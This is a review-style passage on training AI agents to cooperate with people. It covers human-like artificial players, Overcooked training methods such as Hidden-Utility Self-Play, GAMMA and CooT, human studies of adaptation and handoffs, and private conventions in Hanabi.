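Artificial players with built-in human limits play more like people than unlimited ones do, but they miss some human behavior, such as a beginner's hesitation. Simmons and colleagues had 20 people who were new to Lunar Lander play it alone, and compared 22 features of their play with those of artificial players. The players with slow reactions were a distance of 4.1 from the humans and the unlimited players were 7.4 away, compared with 1.2 between two random halves of the human group. People pressed the side thrusters 0.9 times per second, the slow players 1.6 times and the unlimited players 6.1 times. But people took 286 milliseconds to correct a tilt, while the slow players took only 131. The slow players also spent less time doing nothing than people did.

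Knowing a partner's habits is more useful in a game where one particular mistake can be fatal. In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) used a form of team chess in which a coin toss before each move decides whether a strong or a weak player makes it. The weak player on each team was a version of Maia that models people in about the bottom fifth of players. The strong player was Leela on one team and, on the other, a program that looked two moves ahead, allowed for the chance that Maia would make either of them, and chose the move with the best average outcome.

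That program's team won 66.5% of the points, although the program scored only 14% against Leela in ordinary chess. By Leela's evaluation, the program's moves gave away an average of 1.37 percentage points of winning chance, compared with 1.16 for Leela's. But the program's weak teammate gave away 3.37 points per move, while Leela's teammate gave away 4.21. Some of that difference came from traps that the program set for the other team's weak player, and the rest from leaving its own partner in positions that were easier to play. When Hamade and colleagues put a second Maia in the strong player's place, its team lost to Leela's, so being weaker than Leela was not enough to help a teammate win. The program had an exact model of its partner, which no designer has for a real person.

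## Models of human behavior as training partners

The chess program that adjusted for its weak teammate could plan with an exact copy of that teammate. For a real person, a designer has only an approximate model, and some errors in the model matter much more than others. Suppose strangers in the corridor step right 81% of the time. If the model predicts 60%, the best response to it is still to step right, so the error does no harm. If the model predicts 45%, the agent steps left and passes only 19% of the time.

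A model can also be right on average and still mislead the agent. Suppose half of all people always step right, half always step left, and the agent meets the same person several times. A model that pools everyone's choices steps right or left with equal probability at each meeting. An agent trained with it gets past half the time whatever it does, so it doesn't learn to remember the last meeting. With real people, an agent that remembered which way the person went would get past every time after the first meeting.

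### Cloning in kitchens nobody recorded

The 2019 clones learned from a handful of games in the kitchen where the researchers later used them, with hand-chosen inputs that made learning easier. In *Optimal Behavior Prior*, Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022) tried to clone a player across about $10^{13}$ possible kitchens. The player was a simulated human with settings based largely on real play. It played one game with a copy of itself in each of 40 kitchens, and they trained the clone on half of these games. The clone took the full grid as input because inputs that suit every kitchen would be hard to choose by hand.

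In five new kitchens, two copies of this clone began the task but got stuck and never delivered a soup. Yet the clone predicted the simulated human's actions about as well as much more capable models did, because the simulated human waited in about 55% of timesteps. A model that ignores the kitchen and always gives waiting a probability of 55%, and each of the other five actions 9%, has a cross-entropy of about 1.4, compared with 1.8 for guessing evenly. The plain clone went further than this model and gave waiting too much probability, which still produced decent predictions but kept the two copies from finishing a soup.

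Yang and colleagues fixed this by changing the clone's initial weights. A neural network normally begins with random weights, so it has to learn both the basics of cooking and the player's habits from scarce human data. Their method, the *Optimal Behavior Prior*, starts with the weights of a self-play agent trained across many kitchens and then adjusts them with the human data. It assumes only that people play more like an optimal agent than like a random one.

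The adjusted clones scored much closer to the simulated human. Agents trained with these clones were the simulated human's best partners in almost all of the test kitchens, though sometimes by slim margins. They stayed out of its way, while self-play agents often forced it to change course. In most test kitchens, the agents trained with clones did about as well as, or better than, agents trained in that kitchen with human data from it.

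Agents trained with the plain clone did worse than self-play agents, so assuming an optimal partner can be better than using a bad human model. However, the experiment used a simulated human and no real people. The simulated human's main weakness was slowness, and its strategy was much like a self-play agent's, so assuming an optimal partner was less of a mistake than it might be elsewhere.

### Random mistakes and lasting habits

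A designer with no recordings can use a formula for human error instead. The usual one, *Boltzmann rationality*, says that a person follows a sequence of actions $\tau$ with probability

$$P(\tau) \propto e^{\beta R(\tau)},$$

where $R(\tau)$ is the total reward. If $\beta$ is 0, the person acts at random, and as $\beta$ grows, the person comes closer to always choosing the best sequence. This is the standard form of noisy optimality.

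The formula has no room for habits. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, give the example of someone who walks to work by route A four days in a row, although route B is shorter. Boltzmann rationality still predicts route B on the fifth day, because it treats each day's choice as a separate accident. Laidlaw and Dragan instead apply the formula to whole policies:

$$P(\pi) \propto e^{\beta J(\pi)},$$

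where $J(\pi)$ is the policy's expected reward. Good policies are still more likely than bad ones, but each person has one policy and keeps it, so past choices help to predict future ones.

Suppose 20% of people have the habit of taking route A, 80% have the habit of taking route B, and everyone follows their habit nine days out of ten. The chance that a stranger takes route A is then 26%. After they take route A one day, the chance that they take it again the next day is about 65%, and after four days in a row it is almost 90%. A model that treats mistakes as independent would still predict 26%.

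Overcooked has too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan trained a neural network that takes the state of the kitchen and a random vector as input. Each vector produces a different policy, and training rewards the network for policies that score well and differ from one another. They then trained a second network on thousands of games played by these policies to predict a player's next action from the game so far.

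Boltzmann rationality and a self-play policy predicted behavior no better than chance in recordings of human pairs playing in three kitchens. The new model did nearly as well as a behavior-cloning model trained on other people's games, although its only human data was less than three minutes of earlier play from the same game. This suggests that much of what looks like noise in human play is habit.

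It is less clear that knowing about habits made the agents better partners. Agents trained with the new model outscored those trained with Boltzmann rationality in all three kitchens, but giving them a memory of their partner's actions made little difference. An agent without a memory can't recognize a habit, so the improvement probably came from something else, such as more varied partners. Laidlaw and Dragan suggest that agents with a memory may just be hard to train. Another possible reason is that the test partner was a proxy human cloned from many people's games, and the cloning may have averaged away the habits that an agent with a memory could recognize.

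### A partner who wants tomatoes

Both formulas assume that the person is trying to earn the game's reward, but people may want something else. Even the untrained and half-trained partners in Fictitious Co-Play are snapshots of agents learning to earn that reward. Yu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a kitchen called Distant Tomato, where the chefs can make soup from three onions or three tomatoes. The tomatoes are farther away, so onion soup is the better choice. All the partners that Fictitious Co-Play produced here cooked only onion soup, and so did the agent trained with them. When its partner started a tomato soup, the agent added onions and made the soup worthless.

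Yu and colleagues' method, *Hidden-Utility Self-Play*, trains partners that have aims of their own. It begins with a game in which one player, $a$, wants the ordinary task reward $R_t$ and the other, $w$, wants a hidden reward $R_w$ that only $w$ can see. Each player maximizes its own reward, given the other's policy:

$$\max_{\pi_a} J(\pi_a, \pi_w \mid R_t), \qquad \max_{\pi_w} J(\pi_a, \pi_w \mid R_w).$$

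This is no longer a common-payoff game. If $R_w$ gives points for handling tomatoes, $w$ will learn to cook tomato soup even though the team could earn more from onions.

### Can a hidden reward explain anyone?

Yu and colleagues prove a lemma that, for any fixed policy, some hidden reward gives this game an equilibrium in which $w$ plays exactly that policy. The lemma is weaker than it sounds, because a hidden reward of zero everywhere trivially satisfies it. Player $w$ then gains nothing from any action and has no reason to abandon any policy.

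The published proof avoids this by giving each player a bonus for acting unpredictably, with weight $\alpha$. A player with zero reward would then act completely at random, so the hidden reward has to do some work. In a game with a single choice, the best policy for $w$ becomes

$$\pi_w(x) \propto e^{R_w(x)/\alpha},$$

where $x$ is an action. This is the Boltzmann formula again, with $\beta = 1/\alpha$. To reproduce a given policy, one can work backward and set

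$$R_w(x) = \alpha \ln \pi_w(x) + c,$$

where $c$ is any constant. If a person takes tomatoes 90% of the time and onions 10% of the time, and $\alpha$ is 1, tomatoes must be worth $\ln 9$, or about 2.2 points, more than onions.

In a longer game, $a$ first plays a best response to the person's policy. The proof then treats $a$ as part of the kitchen and works backward in the same way, allowing for how each action affects later rewards. In every situation, the reward for the person's most likely action can be any number. Infinitely many hidden rewards therefore fit the same person, and watching them play can't show which one is right. An action the person never takes would need a reward of minus infinity, so the proof strictly covers only policies that give every action some chance.

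The lemma also doesn't cover people who adapt. A fixed policy can respond to where the partner is standing now, but not to what the partner did a minute ago. Someone who stops using tomatoes after the agent ruins two soups doesn't have a fixed policy. Such people are probably common, since participants in the 2019 study seemed to learn to work around an agent's habits.

The bigger problem is that if every policy has a hidden reward that explains it, assuming that a person follows a hidden reward doesn't rule out any action, so it doesn't help predict what they will do. Yu and colleagues also prove that some distribution of hidden rewards would prepare an agent almost perfectly for the real population of partners, but their proof builds that distribution from the population's actual policies, which the designer doesn't know.

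### Searching over rewards

The method therefore depends on restricting the hidden rewards. Yu and colleagues consider only rewards that add up points for events in the kitchen:

$$R_w = \sum_k w_k \phi_k,$$

where $\phi_k$ records whether event $k$ has just happened and $w_k$ is the number of points for it, which can be negative. The events include handling basic items, such as onions and dishes, and anything that earns reward in the real game. This restriction allows the model to make predictions, but the lemma no longer guarantees that it covers everyone. A person who just likes to walk clockwise, for example, may not fit any set of points for onions and dishes.

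Training then goes as follows:

1. Draw many sets of weights at random. For each set, train a pair in which one player wants the hidden reward and the other wants the task reward.
2. Count how often each event happens in each pair's games, and keep the players whose counts differ most. Many sets of weights lead to the same behavior, so most of the rest are near-duplicates.
3. Add an equal number of partners trained on the task reward alone, with a bonus for acting differently from one another. These come from an earlier method, *Maximum Entropy Population* training.
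4. Train the final agent with partners drawn at random from this pool of 36. The agent's own aim is always the task reward.

Steps 2 and 3 both matter. Keeping the near-duplicates made the pool larger but lowered scores with cloned human models in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. Leaving out the partners that optimize the task reward lowered these scores in Counter Circuit.

Yu and colleagues compared the method with Fictitious Co-Play, Maximum Entropy Population training and a third method that also varies the partners. They used cloned models, hand-written scripts and 60 volunteers, about a dozen per kitchen. A selection of the scores shows where the method helped:

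| Test partner | Kitchen | Best of the other three | Hidden-Utility Self-Play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned model | Asymmetric Advantages | 292 | 300 |
| Cloned model | Counter Circuit | 109 | 107 |
| Script that leaves onions on counters | Counter Circuit | 89 | 108 |
| Script that puts tomatoes in pots | Distant Tomato | 23 | 278 |
| Script that puts tomatoes in pots | Many Orders | 283 | 318 |
| People | Many Orders | 324 | 383 |

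The method gained little with cloned models. The clones came from the 2019 study, which used only onions, and they reproduced a narrow part of what people do. The large gain in Distant Tomato shows that the agent can cope with a partner that keeps using tomatoes. But the test was favorable because, although the researchers kept the scripts themselves out of the training pool, random points for kitchen events will produce partners that also keep putting tomatoes in pots.

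The volunteers first played freely and ranked the agents by how helpful they were, placing Hidden-Utility Self-Play clearly first. They then played for the highest score. In Distant Tomato, some people favored tomatoes. The Hidden-Utility Self-Play agent added a tomato to a partly filled tomato pot 1.41 times on average, which the other agents never did. It put the wrong ingredient in such a pot 0.21 times, compared with at least 0.37 for the others. With people who preferred onions, it scored about as well as the other agents.

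The results in the other kitchens provide less evidence about hidden aims. The agents scored similarly with people in Asymmetric Advantages and Coordination Ring. In Counter Circuit, the agent did better and passed more onions over the counter. In Many Orders, it took 5.6 soups per game from the middle pot, while the other agents took about two at most. Using a neglected pot is good play whatever the partner wants, so the training partners with odd aims may have helped mainly by exposing the agent to a wider range of states.

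### Generating new partners

A clone provides one partner and a population provides a few dozen. A *generative model* can produce as many as training needs. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, call their version GAMMA. One neural network compresses a recorded game into 16 numbers, $z$, that summarize how the player behaved. Another uses $z$ and the game so far to predict the player's next action. Training keeps the values of $z$ close to a standard normal distribution, so that a designer can later draw a random $z$ and get a plausible new partner, perhaps one whose style is between two recorded styles. The agent then learns

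$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)}\left[ J(\pi, \pi_z) \right],$$

where $\pi_z$ is the partner that $z$ produces. Each partner keeps the same $z$ for a whole game, so it can have lasting habits, unlike a clone that blends everyone's.

The recordings can come from people or from artificial agents, and a third version of GAMMA uses both. It first learns from 100,000 simulated games, then averages $z$ over a few dozen human games and draws its training partners from near that average. It also uses the human games to adjust how $z$ turns into actions. The model learns how to play from the simulated games, much as it does from self-play in the Optimal Behavior Prior, and the human games are used to choose which kinds of partner to concentrate on.

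A generative model's partners can be only as varied as the games it was trained on. Liang and colleagues built a harder version of Counter Circuit, called Multi-strategy Counter, where the chefs can make onion or tomato soup and a wrong ingredient can ruin the dish. The CoMeDi population, which is meant to contain incompatible conventions, never discovered tomato soup, and neither did the generative model trained on its games.

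### With and without human data

Liang and colleagues then had 80 people play one-minute games with nine kinds of agent, which makes this one of the most direct tests of whether human data is worth collecting. The average scores were:

| Source of training partners | Counter Circuit | The same, with GAMMA | Multi-strategy Counter | The same, with GAMMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play | 26 | 58 | 34 | 65 |
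| CoMeDi | 57 | 72 | 27 | 35 |
| Maximum Entropy Population | 76 | 81 | 64 | 88 |
| Human games | 54 | 60 | 85 | 78 |
| Maximum Entropy Population and human games | – | 91 | – | 93 |

Without GAMMA, the better source of training partners depended on the kitchen. In Counter Circuit, the agent trained with a human clone scored well below the one trained with a Maximum Entropy Population. In Multi-strategy Counter, the clone was the best source by a wide margin. People there could choose between recipes, and a small amount of human data may have exposed the agent to choices that the artificial partners rarely made.

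The clone-trained agent also beat Fictitious Co-Play in both kitchens, the reverse of what Strouse and colleagues found in 2021. Liang and colleagues used 24 partners instead of 96, but that probably doesn't fully explain the difference, since Strouse and colleagues got most of the benefit with only 12. The ranking of data-based and data-free training in one study may therefore not hold in another.

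Comparing the two GAMMA agents that start from the same artificial population gives the fairest estimate of what human data adds. Adding human games raised the score from 81 to 91 in Counter Circuit and from 88 to 93 in Multi-strategy Counter. The published significance tests don't include this comparison, but based on the standard errors, only the Counter Circuit gain is clear. Both gains are small compared with the differences between artificial populations.

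Human data can also do harm if the model relies on it too heavily. In earlier tests in Multi-strategy Counter, the agent scored 104 with people when the researchers adjusted only the part of the model that chooses actions, and 34 when they adjusted the whole model. The researchers attribute the lower score to the small number of human games, which the fully adjusted model probably memorized. Stronger limits on how far the model could move from its starting point later fixed most of the problem in simulation.

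Testing these agents only with a proxy human would have been misleading. The agent trained with a clone did about as well as the GAMMA agent that used both kinds of data when the partner was a held-out clone, but with people in Counter Circuit it scored 54 and the GAMMA agent scored 91. As in 2019, testing with the proxy favored an agent trained with a similar clone, so comparisons between data-based and data-free methods need real people.

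Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, made better use of a generative model without adding any human data. Their method, GOAT, searches for the partners that the agent handles worst. Searching for low scores alone would turn up useless partners, such as one that stands in a corner. GOAT therefore looks for a large gap between how well a partner does with its own copy and how well it does with the agent:

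$$J(\pi_z, \pi_z) - J(\pi_z, \pi).$$

A partner that never makes soup scores zero with anyone, so it creates no gap. The generative model stays frozen during the search, so partners can't learn to sabotage the agent. But searching for a large gap favors partners that work well with themselves, so GOAT may train the agent less with the slow and clumsy partners that caused trouble for self-play agents.

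In a study with 40 people, GOAT scored 38% higher in Multi-strategy Counter than the previous best method, a GAMMA agent trained without human data. In Counter Circuit, their scores did not differ significantly. The study also included an agent trained with a human clone, but not the version of GAMMA that combines human and simulated games. A better search may therefore improve scores more than the human games did in the 2024 study, but nobody has compared the two with the same people.

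The 2026 evidence leaves the same gap, because neither Zhang and colleagues nor Sheng and Paleja (2026) tested an agent trained on human data. In *Beyond Partner Diversity*, Sheng and Paleja argue that recordings of human play are much harder to collect when a team has more than one human, because the agent must also fit in with how the people coordinate with each other. They trained an agent on artificial teams and tested it with 30 people, in teams of two humans and one agent. It outscored other methods that use no human data.

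A designer can also build partners from published human reaction times instead of recordings of the game, as Simmons and colleagues did for Lunar Lander, but these partners vary less than people do. Recordings can supply some of that variety, and they are probably most useful in games like Multi-strategy Counter, where people have real choices that artificial partners may never discover.

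## Adaptation during play

People in the 2019 study seemed to learn an agent's habits and work around them. This raises the team's score even though the agent has learned nothing, so the average score over many games partly measures how well people work around the agent. The average doesn't measure how much trouble this causes them.

### Why fixed partners are poor preparation

A fixed human model's policy $\pi_H(a \mid s)$ depends only on the current state, whereas a learning human's policy $\pi_H(a \mid s, h)$ also depends on the history $h$ of earlier play. Training with fixed partners can teach an agent to recognize a habit, but gives it no reason to help its partner form a better one, because nothing it does changes how the partner will play in the next game. A larger pool of fixed partners has the same limitation. GAMMA's generated partners can respond to earlier events in the same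 game, but they start each new game with no memory of the agent.

Suppose an agent meets the same person ten times in the corridor, and their first steps match half the time. Some people always step the same way. Others learn, and step whichever way would have let them pass last time. These are the average numbers of successful meetings for three possible agents:

| Agent's rule | Person never changes | Person learns |
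|---|---|---|
| Do what would have worked last time | 9.5 | 5 |
| Always step the same way | 5 | 9.5 |
| Step the same way twice, then do what would have worked last time | 9 | 9.5 |

The first rule is the best of the three with people who never change, so an agent trained with fixed partners would learn it. But with someone who learns, both walkers try to correct the same mistake. If the agent steps right and the person steps left, they bump into each other, both switch, and bump again at every later meeting. Real people would presumably break the cycle eventually. The third rule avoids the cycle and loses only half a meeting with people who never change, but an agent can discover that this is worthwhile only by training with partners who learn.

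### Twenty games with one partner

McDonald and Gonzalez (2026), in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium*, present software for running this kind of experiment in a web browser. They tried it with a self-play agent in Cramped Room, where each participant played 20 games with the same partner. After they excluded people who did almost nothing or left the page, 23 people who played with the agent and 18 pairs of people remained.

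The human pairs improved steadily. The teams of one person and one agent showed no significant change and stayed well below the 7.5 dishes per game that two copies of the agent delivered. But the people in these teams delivered more and more of the dishes themselves, and seemed to prefer this to putting onions in the pot.

McDonald and Gonzalez suggest that people were probably still learning, but their improvement was hidden because the agent could do most of the job alone. If a person takes over a delivery that the agent would have made anyway, the score stays the same. This can't be the whole explanation, because two copies of the agent did much better than the mixed teams, which therefore had room to improve. People may have learned to do more of the work without learning to combine it well with the agent's.

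Counting deliveries can also exaggerate the person's share. Fetching a dish, filling it and serving the soup take three of the nine interactions that a soup needs, so someone who makes every delivery may still do only a third of the work. Roessling and colleagues saw a similar division of work with their slowed agent.

In a second study, people played Slime Volleyball, a competitive game, for 30 points against either an agent or another person. Neither group improved much, which McDonald and Gonzalez attribute to the game's difficulty. A flat score can therefore also mean that people had too little practice. That is less likely in Overcooked, where the human pairs improved steadily, but the groups were small and the researchers recruited them separately. McDonald and Gonzalez present both studies as demonstrations of their software.

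### Offers that agents ignore

To tell cooperation apart from two players working side by side, *Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2026) compares Forced Coordination, which requires cooperation, with Counter Circuit, where either chef can make a soup alone.

Their measure counts cases in which one player's action makes a later action by the other possible. Write $\text{add}(a)$ for the facts that action $a$ makes true and $\text{pre}(a)$ for the facts that must be true before someone can take it. Player $i$ depends on an earlier action by player $j$ if

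$$\text{add}(a_j^{t}) \subseteq \text{pre}(a_i^{t+k}).$$

For example, one chef puts an onion on the counter and the other picks it up. The handoff counts as constructive only if the onion contributes to the team's goal and the chefs don't just pass it back and forth.

The researchers tested four agents with 36 people. COLE, like the other three, trains with a varied population of partners.

| Agent | Counter Circuit: score | Constructive handoffs | Human offers ignored | Forced Coordination: score | Constructive handoffs | Human offers ignored |
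|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76 | 1.9 | 70% | 57 | 11.4 | 38% |
| Maximum Entropy Population | 50 | 0.9 | 82% | 44 | 8.7 | 40% |
| Hidden-Utility Self-Play | 41 | 1.4 | 81% | 61 | 12.1 | 41% |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 23 | 1.0 | 98% | 35 | 7.1 | 37% |

In Forced Coordination, scores and constructive handoffs were closely correlated ($r = 0.81$). This is almost inevitable, because three onions and a dish have to cross the counter for every soup. At 20 points per soup, COLE's average score of 57 is 2.85 soups, which should take 11.4 handoffs, the same number as in the table.

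In Counter Circuit, the correlation was only 0.19. COLE's teams made almost four soups per game with about two constructive handoffs, so the chefs must have made many soups without passing anything to each other. Scores were even less informative when agents played with their own copies. COLE and Hidden-Utility Self-Play both scored 120, but COLE made 10.2 constructive handoffs and Hidden-Utility Self-Play made 1.8.

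A low number of handoffs isn't necessarily a fault, since two chefs can do well by each making their own soup. The ignored offers are more worrying, but the measure counts any onion on the counter as an offer, even if the person only wanted to free their hands. Biswas and colleagues avoided this problem in a separate test, where a scripted chef's job was to pass onions to the agent. COLE ignored 89% of these offers and Maximum Entropy Population ignored 76%. The other two agents, one of them Hidden-Utility Self-Play, ignored every offer and scored zero. Yu and colleagues' version of Hidden-Utility Self-Play did well in the same kitchen with a script that left onions on counters, so the result may depend on the particular agents the researchers trained.

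In preliminary experiments, adding a reward for constructive handoffs made them more common in training without lowering the score much. The researchers did not test these agents with people. Rewarding handoffs can also backfire. Sheng and Paleja found that agents learned to pass objects back and forth without getting closer to making a soup. The rule against returned objects should prevent the simplest version of this.

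### Learning from the last five games

An agent that ignores offers might do better if it could learn its partner's habits. *CooT* does this with a transformer, the type of neural network used in most language models. A transformer can learn a pattern from examples in its input, so the agent can adapt to a new partner without changing its weights.

The researchers first trained 36 partners with hidden rewards, as in Hidden-Utility Self-Play, and a best response to each one. They then showed the transformer several games between one partner and its best response, together with a separate state $s$, and trained it to predict the best response's action $\hat{a}$ in that state. Training minimizes

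$$-\ln M_\theta(\hat{a} \mid s, C),$$

where $C$ is the set of games and $M_\theta$ gives the transformer's probability for the action. With a new partner, $C$ starts out empty. The agent adds each game as it finishes and keeps only the last five.

The agent averaged 69 points with unfamiliar artificial partners in five kitchens, compared with 56 for Hidden-Utility Self-Play. Most of its improvement came in the first 15 games. When the researchers suddenly replaced its partner with one that had different habits, the agent took between one and six games to recover. Storing more than five games made it perform worse, probably because the older games no longer showed how the partner was playing. This is a reason to doubt that the method would keep improving in a long partnership.

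In the human study, 36 people played eight rounds in Coordination Ring with each of four agents, in random order:

| Agent | Score with people | Rating for adaptivity | Chosen as best partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooT | 63.5 | 3.1 | 18 people |
| Maximum Entropy Population | 53.0 | 2.9 | 8 people |
| Clone of the best responses | 51.0 | 1.8 | 5 people |
| Hidden-Utility Self-Play | 40.5 | 2.2 | 5 people |

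The clone also learned by imitating best responses, but it couldn't look back at earlier games. Its lower score suggests that access to earlier games helped, although the two agents also used different networks. How much the CooT agent adapted to people is less clear. It had only eight rounds with each person, about half as many as it needed with artificial partners, and an average over those rounds doesn't show whether it improved. People rated it only slightly more adaptive than the Maximum Entropy Population agent, but in their written comments they mentioned adaptation more often for CooT than for any other agent.

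The artificial partners didn't learn from the agent, even in the test where the researchers switched them. Training therefore encouraged CooT to follow its partner's habits, but did little to teach it what to do when the partner is also trying to follow.

### Training with partners who follow

Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026), in *NestRL*, train an agent with partners who do adapt. Their version of Overcooked has three recipes, and each needs one ingredient from each chef. If one chef prepares lettuce and the other prepares tomato, they have nothing to serve. The chefs can't talk, so they have to agree on a recipe by watching each other. Training has three levels:

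1. The researchers write simple policies that don't take the partner into account.
2. They train several partners with these policies. Each partner learns to work out which recipe the other chef has chosen and to follow.
3. They freeze these adaptive partners and train the final agent with them.

A partner with frozen weights can still adapt during a game by responding to what it has seen. The second-level partners learned to wait, and in 85.5% of games they chose a recipe after the simple policy had chosen one. The final agent learned to choose first. It did so in 79.6% of games, and its partner usually adopted its choice. When agents trained only with the simple policies played with the waiting partners, they chose first in 23% to 46% of games, and often neither chef took the lead.

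The researchers trained six kinds of network, each with the simple policies and with nested training. Success with unfamiliar adaptive partners ranged from 35% to 63% after training with the simple policies and from 68% to 92% after nested training. All six did better with nested training, so most of the benefit seems to come from the training partners and not from a particular network. But the test partners had learned in the same way as the partners in nested training, which favored that method.

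Training two agents at the same time would also expose them to adaptation, but they may develop private signals that nobody else understands. In these experiments, such agents always succeeded with their training partners but only 19% of the time with others. Biswas and colleagues prove that nested training avoids private signals if the simple policies contain none, the partners at each level stay frozen, and a single policy could do perfectly with all of them. The last condition is hard to satisfy in the corridor, where no policy can be sure to pass both a person who always steps right and one who always steps left at the first meeting. It is easier to satisfy in a kitchen where the agent can wait and watch without losing points.

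When each partner could make only some of the recipes, the agent learned to pick up an ingredient and see how its partner reacted. If the partner couldn't use that ingredient, the agent switched to a suitable one 61% of the time, but it succeeded in only 21% of the games in which it switched. Its overall success rate of 77% came mostly from choosing a suitable ingredient first.

In the human study, 25 people played two rounds of five games with the new agent and two rounds with PACE, an earlier agent that tries to identify which of its training partners its current partner resembles. Teams delivered a dish in 79.6% of games with the new agent and 52.0% with PACE ($p = .024$). Within rounds, the success rate also rose significantly more with the new agent than with PACE, where it stayed about the same.

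In this comparison, PACE had trained only with fixed partners. With nested training, it reached 83% in simulation, about the same as the new agent's 82%, so the result with people is better evidence for nested training than for the rest of the method. The rise within rounds may have come from the agent learning about people, people learning to follow the agent, or both.

This study also measured some of the burden on the human partner. On a seven-point scale, people reported less effort with the new agent than with PACE (5.6 against 6.8) and less frustration (4.3 against 6.2), and they felt less rushed (4.9 against 6.6). However, teams with PACE failed much more often, which is frustrating in itself, so these ratings can't show how much work people did to accommodate each agent.

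### Steering toward better teamwork

An agent that adapts to a person's plan may just help them carry out a poor one. Sheng and Paleja therefore reward an agent for moving its team toward better ways of playing. Their method, Influence-Based Team Steering, works as follows:

1. Train a pool of artificial teams. Players earn a bonus for actions that make a useful follow-up by a teammate more likely, and another for acting differently from the other teams.
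2. Train a network to estimate, from recent play, which team in the pool the current team most resembles.
3. Train the agent with frozen partners from the pool, and give it a bonus when its team starts to resemble better ones.

If the network gives probability $p_t(m)$ to team $m$, and $S(m)$ is that team's quality on a scale from 0 to 1, the estimated quality of the recent play $h_t$ is

$$Q(h_t) = \sum_m p_t(m)\, S(m).$$

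The steering bonus is proportional to the improvement over the next $\Delta$ steps:

$$\max\left(Q(h_{t+\Delta}) - Q(h_t),\, 0\right).$$

Suppose the pool has a good team with quality 0.9 and a poor one with quality 0.4. If the probability of the good team rises from 30% to 70%, the estimate rises from 0.55 to 0.75, an improvement of 0.20. The agent receives no penalty when the estimate falls, so in principle it could earn the bonus repeatedly by letting the team get worse and then better. The ordinary reward for soup should discourage this.

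In the human study, ten people each played alone with the agent, and another 20 played with it in pairs. Both groups used three kitchens, which gave six settings for comparing the agents. The new agent significantly outscored both rivals in two of them. In Pipeline, where onions must pass through a long chain to reach a pot, it scored 251 with one person, compared with 217 for Maximum Entropy Population and 174 for GAMMA. In Forced Coordination with two people, it scored 479, compared with 435 and 423 respectively. With only ten teams per setting, the study could easily have missed smaller differences in the other four.

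The game also waited for every player to choose an action before it moved on, so slow players didn't set the team back. Each team played only one formal game per kitchen with each agent, which gave people little time to learn the agent's habits. Participants trusted the machine teammates less than the human ones, despite the higher scores.

### When people get a chance to learn

Research on AI advice also suggests that people need a chance to learn about a machine before they can work well with it. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reanalyzed 74 studies of tasks such as classifying images and predicting house prices. An earlier review of the same studies had found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

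Only ten of the studies gave participants the right answer after each decision, and only three of those tracked how participants' use of the AI changed over time. Berger and colleagues compared results with and without this feedback, measuring in standard deviations how much better a person and an AI did together than the better of the two did alone. When the AI explained its advice but people got no feedback, the pair did worse by 0.31 (95% interval, −0.48 to −0.11). With both explanations and feedback, the pair did better by 0.30, but the interval included zero (−0.18 to 0.48). Feedback without explanations made no clear difference.

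None of the studies gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so another difference between the studies may explain the pattern. Relying on AI for longer may also have drawbacks. Max Planck Neuroscience's *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams* (2026), which announced the journal publication of the reanalysis in October, quotes researcher Stefan Herzog's warning that people who leave mental work to AI may learn less or even lose skills.

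Taking advice is also very different from sharing a kitchen. A person can usually think about advice and reject it, whereas an Overcooked agent acts at the same time as the person and may be standing in the way. Players get feedback by seeing whether soups are delivered, but the agent doesn't explain why it is waiting at a pot. The reanalysis is therefore a reason to study how people learn about Overcooked agents, but its figures are little help in estimating how much that learning would raise a team's score.

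The longest partnership in these Overcooked studies was the 20 games with the CoGrid agent, in an experiment that lasted about 15 minutes. These studies don't show whether people and adaptive agents would keep improving over weeks or settle into a routine that suits the agent better than the person.

A simple experiment could separate the agent's learning from the person's. After a person and a CooT agent have played several games, researchers could clear the agent's stored games and see how far the score falls, which would show how much the team relies on what the agent has learned. They could also keep the stored games and bring in a new person to see how much the team relies on what the first person has learned. Recordings of the games could show how often people wait, turn back or take a longer route because of the agent, which would measure part of their effort more directly than a questionnaire.

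## Evidence from Hanabi, driving and language-model agents

In the original Overcooked kitchens, both chefs can see everything that matters, so either can notice the other going the wrong way and change plans. In Hanabi, a common-payoff card game, players see their partner's cards but not their own, so they depend heavily on conventions.

In two-player Hanabi, the players build five stacks of cards, one per color, each running from 1 to 5. Every correctly played card earns a point, up to 25. On each turn, a player can play a card, discard one, or use one of eight hint tokens to point out all the cards of one color or one number in the partner's hand. Discarding recovers a token. The team loses one of its three lives when a player plays a card that doesn't fit its stack, and the game ends when all three are gone. In some studies the team then keeps its points, while in others its score drops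 to zero, so scores from different studies aren't always comparable.

Hanabi players have too few hints to identify every card, so good partners read more into a hint than its literal content. If someone uses a hint to point out a single red card, that card is probably worth playing, even if its number is still unknown.

### Private codes

Self-play agents in Hanabi can learn codes that help only the partners they trained with. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) gives the example of a hint about red that means "play the second card", whatever the hint reveals about the cards. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) reports that learned agents from separate training runs scored only slightly above zero when paired with each other.

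Hu and colleagues designed Other-Play to prevent such codes. In their example, two players choose among ten levers and get a reward only if they pull the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Self-play agents settle on one of the nine and get 1 with their copies, but agents from separate runs usually choose different levers. Other-Play trains an agent with a copy that sees the nine identical levers in a shuffled order. Choosing one of those levers then succeeds only one time in nine, for an average reward of 0.11, while choosing the tenth always gives 0.9. Agents from every training run therefore learn to choose the tenth lever.

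In Hanabi, the interchangeable labels are the colors. Shuffling them helped a great deal, and so did an extra task in which the agent had to predict which of its own cards were playable:

| Training | Score with training partner | Score in cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 24.0 | 2.5 |
| Self-play with the prediction task | 24.1 | 17.7 |
| Other-Play | 23.9 | 15.3 |
| Other-Play with the prediction task | 24.1 | 22.1 |

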